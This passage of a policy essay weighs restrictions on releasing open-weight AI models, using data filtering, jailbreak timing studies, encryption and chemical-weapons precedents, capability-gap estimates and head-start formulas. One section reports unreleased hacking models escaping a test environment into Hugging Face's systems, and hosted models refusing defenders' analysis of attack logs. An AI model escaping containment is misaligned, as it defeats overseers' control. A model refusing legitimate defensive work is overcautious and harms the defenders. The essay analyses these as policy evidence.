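O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 rounds of adjustment. The models still failed to learn much of it. Earlier protections, which developers added after training, had usually failed within a few hundred rounds. An attacker with better data or more computing power might succeed, but would first have to collect the data. The research dataset and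 its test questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and a truly dangerous dataset might be harder to assemble.

But the filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding another protection made this harder, though none of the protections withstood a combination of attacks. Filtering therefore works best at stopping a model from supplying dangerous facts from memory. Someone who has the relevant book could still ask the model to explain it.

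O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the text could read it without the model, so the model may add little. That is true for a trained chemist but less convincing for a beginner who can't understand the text, since models are good at explaining difficult material.

The experiment tested biology, using small models that were less capable than the best of their size. Filtering may be harder in chemistry, because research on pesticides and medicines overlaps with research on weapons. A strict filter might make a model worse at useful chemistry, while a looser one might leave enough information for a capable model to infer what was removed.

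### Refusals and filters on hosted models

Developers of hosted models mostly rely on other protections. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are filters like the one Anthropic trained for Fable 5. The model may still contain the dangerous knowledge, but the developer tries to keep it from users.

The UK AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the effort required has risen. Its experts needed ten minutes to get one model to answer prohibited biology questions, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. A novice would probably need far longer.

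A developer that hosts its model can also ban users. CBS News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*).

Users can easily remove an open-weight model's refusals and switch off any classifier. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that refusals may still be useful because they can deter casual misuse, even if a determined attacker can remove them. Filtering the training data is more promising for open weights because it leaves no hidden knowledge for users to unlock.

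In Anthropic's September tests, its experts mostly used a version of the model without its usual refusals. Their ratings are therefore a reasonable guide to what the company would give away by publishing the weights, but of little use for judging what an ordinary Fable customer can get.

### A trial that would settle more

The evidence shows that a model is more than a textbook. People with models have answered more questions correctly and written better plans than people without them, and models now give better advice on failed experiments than many specialists do. There is no comparable evidence that a novice with a model could make a chemical weapon. The published laboratory trial tested older models in another science and found at most a modest benefit. The expert ratings suggest that models give more help to people who already have training, but those experts did not repeat the work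 without the model for comparison.

A more informative trial would have people carry out harmless chemistry that requires similar skills to dangerous chemistry. Some participants should be novices and others trained chemists, because Aum's chemists would not have needed the same help as beginners. One group would have textbooks and the internet, a second would also have the best existing open-weight model, and a third would have the new model without its safeguards. Comparing the second and third groups would show what releasing the new model would add, which is the marginal risk that NTIA wanted officials to measure.

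The trial would also have to be large. If 6.6 per cent of people succeeded without the new model, as in the internet group in Boston, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They could use fewer people if they chose easier tasks or measured how far each person got.

Even a large trial would leave out some obstacles, such as buying controlled precursors without attracting attention. It would also take time. Hong and colleagues finished their experiment in August 2025 and published the results the following February, after newer models had come out. To get results before a developer decides whether to publish a model's weights, researchers would need to have the laboratory, tasks and participants ready before the model was finished.

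## Where the precedents fit model weights and where they do not

Until somebody runs a trial like that, nobody can say with much confidence how much harm releasing a new model's weights would cause. People who argue about release have relied on history instead, and they know the history of encryption best.

### How advocates use the precedents

The Electronic Frontier Foundation compared the June 2026 directive against Anthropic with the old encryption controls. It argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech concerns, and that Anthropic's competitors, which the directive did not cover, were already catching up. It accepted that the cybersecurity risks might eventually justify limited rules.

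Castro (2024) wrote *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* to NTIA for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Castro said that limiting the lawful distribution of encryption had "no impact on bad actors" and would have left American users and businesses less secure. Castro expected restrictions on open-weight models to fail in the same way, and wanted officials to intervene closer to the point where a crime occurs. Castro noted that when bank robbers such as John Dillinger began using getaway cars, the government put more resources into policing rather than banning cars.

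Castro is probably right about determined criminals, who could download PGP. But the National Research Council thought the controls had held back smaller companies and poorer governments, so "no impact" goes too far. CEPA, a think tank that cited the center's argument in 2024, wrote that the Clinton administration loosened the controls in 1996 once their costs were clear. Yet the 1996 rules still tied 56-bit exports to key recovery, and most foreign customers waited until 2000 for a 128-bit browser, so officials got much of what they wanted for several more years.

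People who favour restriction more often cite arms control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They think that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22, and restrict some AI research. Governments would also have to admit inspectors and declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

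Their precedents include the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which governments declared 97 weapons production facilities, and the American law that applied the convention to private companies. But they do not propose recalling open-weight models that developers have already released, because they consider it infeasible to stop people using those models. Their draft would forbid only large amounts of further training. They therefore agree with their opponents about published weights. Their opponents cite different precedents partly because they are thinking about files rather than data centres.

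### The cases side by side

| Case | What officials restricted | Independent sources | Cost of copying | Physical bottleneck | Who bore the cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic research, 1977–81 | Papers and inventions | A few dozen researchers in several countries | Almost nothing | None | Academics and inventors | Short delays |
| Encryption software, 1990s | Exports of strong products | Hundreds of foreign products, few of them mass-market | Almost nothing | None | Software companies and ordinary users | Probably a few years' delay in everyday use |
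| Bomb instructions | Sharing with criminal intent or knowledge (US); possession (UK) | Many books and websites | Almost nothing | Ingredients, under separate laws | Some innocent readers | Some convictions, but the texts remain easy to find |
| Methamphetamine precursors, 1995 | Bulk supply | A few large factories | Each batch needs new material | The precursors | Suppliers and, under later rules, people with colds | Price tripled, then recovered within four months |
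| Chemical weapons | Weapons, precursors and factories | Governments and the chemical industry | Each batch needs new material | Precursors and plants | Chemical companies | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles, but some use continued |
| Novichok formulas | Chemical structures | A few state laboratories | Almost nothing | Ingredients and skilled chemists | Doctors and inspectors | Structures stayed secret until 2008 |
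| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Foreigners' access | One company with close rivals | Users receive no copy | The company's servers | All customers | Controls ended after 18 days |
| Published weights | Only proposals so far | Several developers, mostly Chinese | A download | Chips, for the largest models | Businesses and researchers, under a ban | None yet |

Restrictions were most effective where users depended on a few suppliers and least effective where anyone could make a copy at home. Published weights seem much like encryption software in how easily they can be copied, while training a new model seems more like chemical manufacturing in its dependence on a few suppliers. But the table cannot show that the number of suppliers caused the results. Other differences may also have mattered, such as chemical weapons being less useful to most armies than encryption is to most people.

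### A model can attack as well as defend

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It can hide a criminal's messages from the police, but it cannot break into a hospital's computers. Supporters in the 1990s could therefore argue that each new user gained protection without directly endangering anyone else. That argument does not apply to a general-purpose AI model, which people can use to harm others directly.

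Open-source projects often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before the fixed program reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The same ability to understand code would help a programmer write the fix.

An intrusion at Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, in July 2026 involved both uses. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models, with reduced safeguards, when the models got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Commey, the defenders first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The defenders then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers,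 which also kept the evidence private.

A ban on open-weight models would have taken away the defenders' tool without affecting the attacking models. But this was one unusual incident, and the companies could give known responders a hosted version that does not refuse such work. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted self-hosted model ready for work the hosted models refuse.

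The encryption precedent is therefore a poor guide to the danger of releasing weights, but it is more useful for judging the harm of restricting them, because in both cases much of that harm falls on people trying to protect themselves.

### Writing a program and training a model

Phil Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP alone. If officials had deleted every copy, another programmer could have written something similar from the published methods. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), however, takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.

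Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running them. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips. Governments therefore have a far better chance of controlling who trains these models than they had of controlling who wrote encryption software.

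They may not need to watch many sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would take about a week to reach the level at which their treaty requires monitoring, and two years to reach the level it forbids. A data centre with 100,000 such chips is hard to hide, though one with fewer than 100 may be very hard to find.

However, a limit on computing power becomes less effective as researchers learn to train better models with less of it. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research, relying on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. Their proposal then has the same problem the NSA had in 1977, since ideas can't be controlled by inspecting factories.

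A Lawfare article describes the existing chip controls as a cautionary tale, because China's gap with the United States narrowed during three years of tightening. The controls may have done little, but we don't know how far behind Chinese developers would have been without them.

Having few suppliers also helps less in restricting weights than in restricting chemicals. If four of five precursor factories stop selling, the fifth may not be able to meet the demand, so the price rises. But a single AI developer that still publishes its weights can supply everyone. The governments of all the leading developers therefore have to cooperate, or the restriction lasts only until the most capable developer still publishing catches up.

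Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They think an American-Chinese agreement without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before somebody in a third country caught up. These are rough estimates from 2025, but if they are approximately right, Chinese participation would make the delay about four times as long.

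### Copying what somebody else has trained

Weeraman once received a T-shirt from the OpenBSD project with the complete source code of its Blowfish cipher printed on the back. A patient person could have typed it into a computer.

Nobody could do that with Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each. But downloading a file of that size takes only a little over three hours on a gigabit connection, and the copy is as good as the original. Once a developer has published a model, restricting it is about as hard as restricting PGP was. Officials would also have to recognise altered copies, because many of the more than two million models that Hugging Face hosted by 2025 were adapted from other models.

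Running the model takes much more hardware than downloading it. Commey notes that Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialised chips working together. A small hospital may therefore be able to download the model but not use it, unless it rents the hardware. A criminal faces the same obstacle, although smaller models can run on less hardware.

The best time to restrict weights is before publication. A government that keeps every copy of a model inside a few companies has more control than the NSA had over a cipher, because readers of a research paper would need their own training run to reconstruct the weights. That control lasts until another developer publishes an equivalent model.

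### How far behind the open-weight models are

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding a closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the time between their releases. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* after the cryptography announcements of early December. On 3 December, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

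Estimates for particular skills differ. The British figures from July 2026 come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in skills such as finding vulnerabilities, and also tested them on simulated computer networks. One network required 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests, including eight whose questions were not public.

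| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best Chinese open-weight model | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills, short tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills, simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
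| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private tests suggests that some open-weight models do better on questions their developers could see in advance. If so, the shortest estimates may be too short. AISI also found that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025.

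An average score can hide differences in the abilities that matter most. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, higher than any earlier open-weight model. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 got all the way through the 32-step network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

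AISI warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open-weight models would match the unusually large advances that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. All these estimates also measure the gap from a closed model's release. A laboratory's unreleased models may be further ahead, so information that can be discovered only with those models may stay secret longer than the gap suggests.

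Other factors could shorten the delay. R Street's *Model Panic* says that several AI agents working together had reproduced the capability of a restricted frontier model, so an attacker may not have to wait for a single open-weight model that is just as good. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments could no longer confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. AISI looked at much the same trend and saw a short window for defenders to prepare. The value of that window depends on what they need to fix.

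### What a few months can repair

Withholding a model can delay outsiders for no longer than the shorter of two periods:

delay ≤ min(time to an equivalent open-weight model, time to a leak)

If an equivalent model will appear in six months, withholding the weights delays others from obtaining such a model by at most six months, or by two if somebody leaks the weights after two months.

Suppose a developer's weights have about a 5 per cent chance of leaking each month. If an open-weight equivalent is six months away, withholding the weights delays public access by about 5.2 months on average, so even perfect security would add less than a month. If the equivalent were two years away, the same risk of a leak would cut the average delay to about 14 months. Better security therefore adds much more delay when competitors are far behind, or when their governments have also agreed to hold back.

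Six months is plenty of time to repair an ordinary software flaw, provided the developer tells the program's maintainers about it or lets them use the model. But the maintainers also have to get the repair onto users' computers. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, the model wrote its attacks after the repair was public but before users had the update, so the time a repair takes should be measured until most users have installed it.

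Replacing weak cryptography takes longer. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027. The public first heard of the discoveries in early December 2026. If open models trail closed ones by seven months, counted from then, they would catch up in early July, just after the two companies expect to finish. If they trail by three months, they would catch up in early March, possibly before the companies have finished. Most other organisations will probably need longer to migrate. Open models could catch up later than these dates, because the models that made the discoveries were unreleased and nobody has published a measure of the open-closed gap in cryptanalysis.

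A delay of a few months would help even less against a model that could help somebody make a chemical weapon, because people can't be made immune to sarin. Governments could use the time to strengthen checks on ingredients, but the EU took more than six years to tighten its first limits on explosives precursors. The delay would still prevent any attack that would have happened during those months, but the danger afterwards would be much the same.

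Commey gives a formula for the chance that a head start works. A developer first gives the model to selected defenders and plans to publish it after a period τ, in years. If the defenders need 1/μ years on average to put protection in place, and capable adversaries need 1/λ years to get an equivalent model, the chance that the defenders finish before both the adversaries and the public release is

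μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With a one-year head start, the formula gives these results:

| Defenders' average time | Adversaries need 6 months on average | Adversaries need 3 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 months | 55% | 38% |
| 2 years | 18% | 11% |

Extending the head start hardly helps in the last case. Even if the developer never published the model, the chance would remain below 12 per cent, because the adversaries would nearly always get an equivalent first. Cutting the defenders' average time from two years to five months would help much more, raising the chance from 11 to 38 per cent.

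The formula treats both times as random and independent, each with a chance of success that stays the same from month to month. But many real repairs take more than a week, however lucky the team is. The open-closed gap is also only a rough estimate of the adversaries' time. A foreign intelligence service might steal the weights sooner, and a small criminal group might need months to learn to use a model it has already downloaded.

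### Who has to wait?

Commey's paper is mainly about whether withholding a model leaves society better off. It divides the people affected into capable adversaries, such as foreign intelligence services; opportunists, who will misuse a model only if it is easy to get; and the many defenders who protect their own systems. Withholding a model helps most if it delays adversaries and opportunists more than defenders.

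It may do the opposite. A spy agency can steal weights or train a copy on a hosted model's answers, but a town council that wants to secure its network probably cannot. Suppose a model would be equally useful to everyone who lacked it. Publishing it then adds e^(−λt) of that usefulness to a group's expected ability after t years, where 1/λ is again the average time the group needs to get a substitute. In Commey's main example, adversaries need about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43, so after one year publication adds 39 per cent of the model's usefulness to the adversaries' expected ability and 50 per cent to the defenders'.

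Those figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the adversaries took five years on average and the defenders eight months, publication would add 82 per cent to the adversaries and only 22 per cent to the defenders. Opportunists usually have no other source, so they gain nearly the full amount under either set of assumptions.

To compare policies, Commey adds the benefits of open access, the harm from misuse and a one-time cost for releasing something nobody can recall. The model then ranks four choices:

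- The developer keeps control of access indefinitely.
- It gives selected defenders a head start, then publishes the weights.
- It publishes immediately, with safeguards that users can remove.
- It publishes immediately with minimal restrictions.

In the main example, the best option is a head start followed by publication after 1.72 years. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, ahead of permanent control, and release with minimal restrictions is last. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, partly because head starts in the model were capped at two years. The example also assumes that adversaries need about a year to find a substitute, which is longer than any estimate of the open-closed gap.

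Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Head start for defenders | 31.3% |
| Permanent control | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

The percentages count combinations of assumptions that Commey chose to test, and they change with the ranges of those assumptions, so the 44 per cent is not the probability that immediate release is right. Permanent control was best in 7.7 per cent of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3 per cent with wider ones. It was also best more often when Commey assumed more opportunistic misuse, in 2.5 per cent of cases in the lowest quarter of the range and 38.2 per cent in the highest.

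The assumptions about benefits favour openness. In the main example, a release with safeguards yields more than four times the yearly benefit of permanent control. Commey varies the size of this advantage but never reverses it, and calls this ordering the model's most consequential structural assumption. Someone who thinks hosted access already provides most of the benefits would get different results.

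The model is most useful as a list of what to measure before deciding. Nobody has good figures for how long serious adversaries need to get an equivalent AI model, how many opportunists would misuse a public one, or how quickly defenders turn access into working protection. Without those figures, a developer can get almost any answer by choosing convenient numbers.

*The Open Weight Paradox* also suggests that people denied a model may turn to less visible sources. It cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that people ignore workplace rules, but it is weak evidence about bans on weights, because those employees could still reach the prohibited tools with a web browser. A law against publishing a model could leave people with no equivalent to use instead.

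### Why a few famous cases cannot give a success rate

Even if we understood each precedent perfectly, we would not know how often restrictions work, because the cases people remember are not a random sample. PGP led to a criminal investigation, the legal export of its source code in printed books, and hero status for its creator, but when a secrecy order works, the public does not hear about the invention.

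This can distort the record badly. Suppose governments tried 20 restrictions and half of them failed. If people remember eight of the failures but only two of the successes, they will think that 80 per cent of restrictions fail. Many of the best accounts of the encryption controls also come from opponents of those controls, including Diffie, Bernstein and EFF. Their accounts may be accurate and still leave us with an unrepresentative sample of disputes over restrictions.

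Restrictions can also get too much credit. As with the Novichoks, the absence of an attack may mean only that nobody was able or willing to attempt one.

Counting successes among the known cases would not help much. If two of a random sample of six restrictions had succeeded, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 4 to 78 per cent. The known cases are not a random sample, and they are not independent, because American officials used the same arms-export law against cryptographers, PGP and files for 3D-printed guns.

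People also disagree about what counts as failure. The encryption controls failed if their aim was to keep strong encryption from every foreigner, but they probably worked for a while if it was to slow everyday use. It isn't clear that they had to end when they did. One common explanation is that internet commerce could not grow without stronger encryption. Bernstein disputes this on the cr.yp.to blog (2024), pointing out that Amazon's revenue rose from $15.75 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while the controls were still in force. Amazon might have grown faster without them, and the figures don't show how much business foreign customers avoided. Still, Amazon's growth is a reason to doubt that commerce made the controls impossible to keep.

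The same disagreement has already begun over the June 2026 directive. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, thinks the reversal showed how hard it was to restrict two models while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) puts more weight on the administration's volatility. A third reading is that the directive worked, because Anthropic added a safety filter and promised the government early access to its models. One episode is not enough to show which reading is right, and advocates can cite it for any of them.

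AI releases far outnumber the older cases, so they could eventually provide better evidence. Commey compares five, from GPT-2, whose largest version OpenAI withheld for 264 days after announcing it in 2019, to Kimi K3, whose weights came out 11 days after it was announced, but says that five hand-picked cases cannot give a rate either. Commey suggests that developers and reviewers record when each model was announced, when people could first use it on a server, when its weights came out and when different groups could run it. If they also recorded when defenders had working protection, researchers could check whether withholding a model had given defenders a useful head start.
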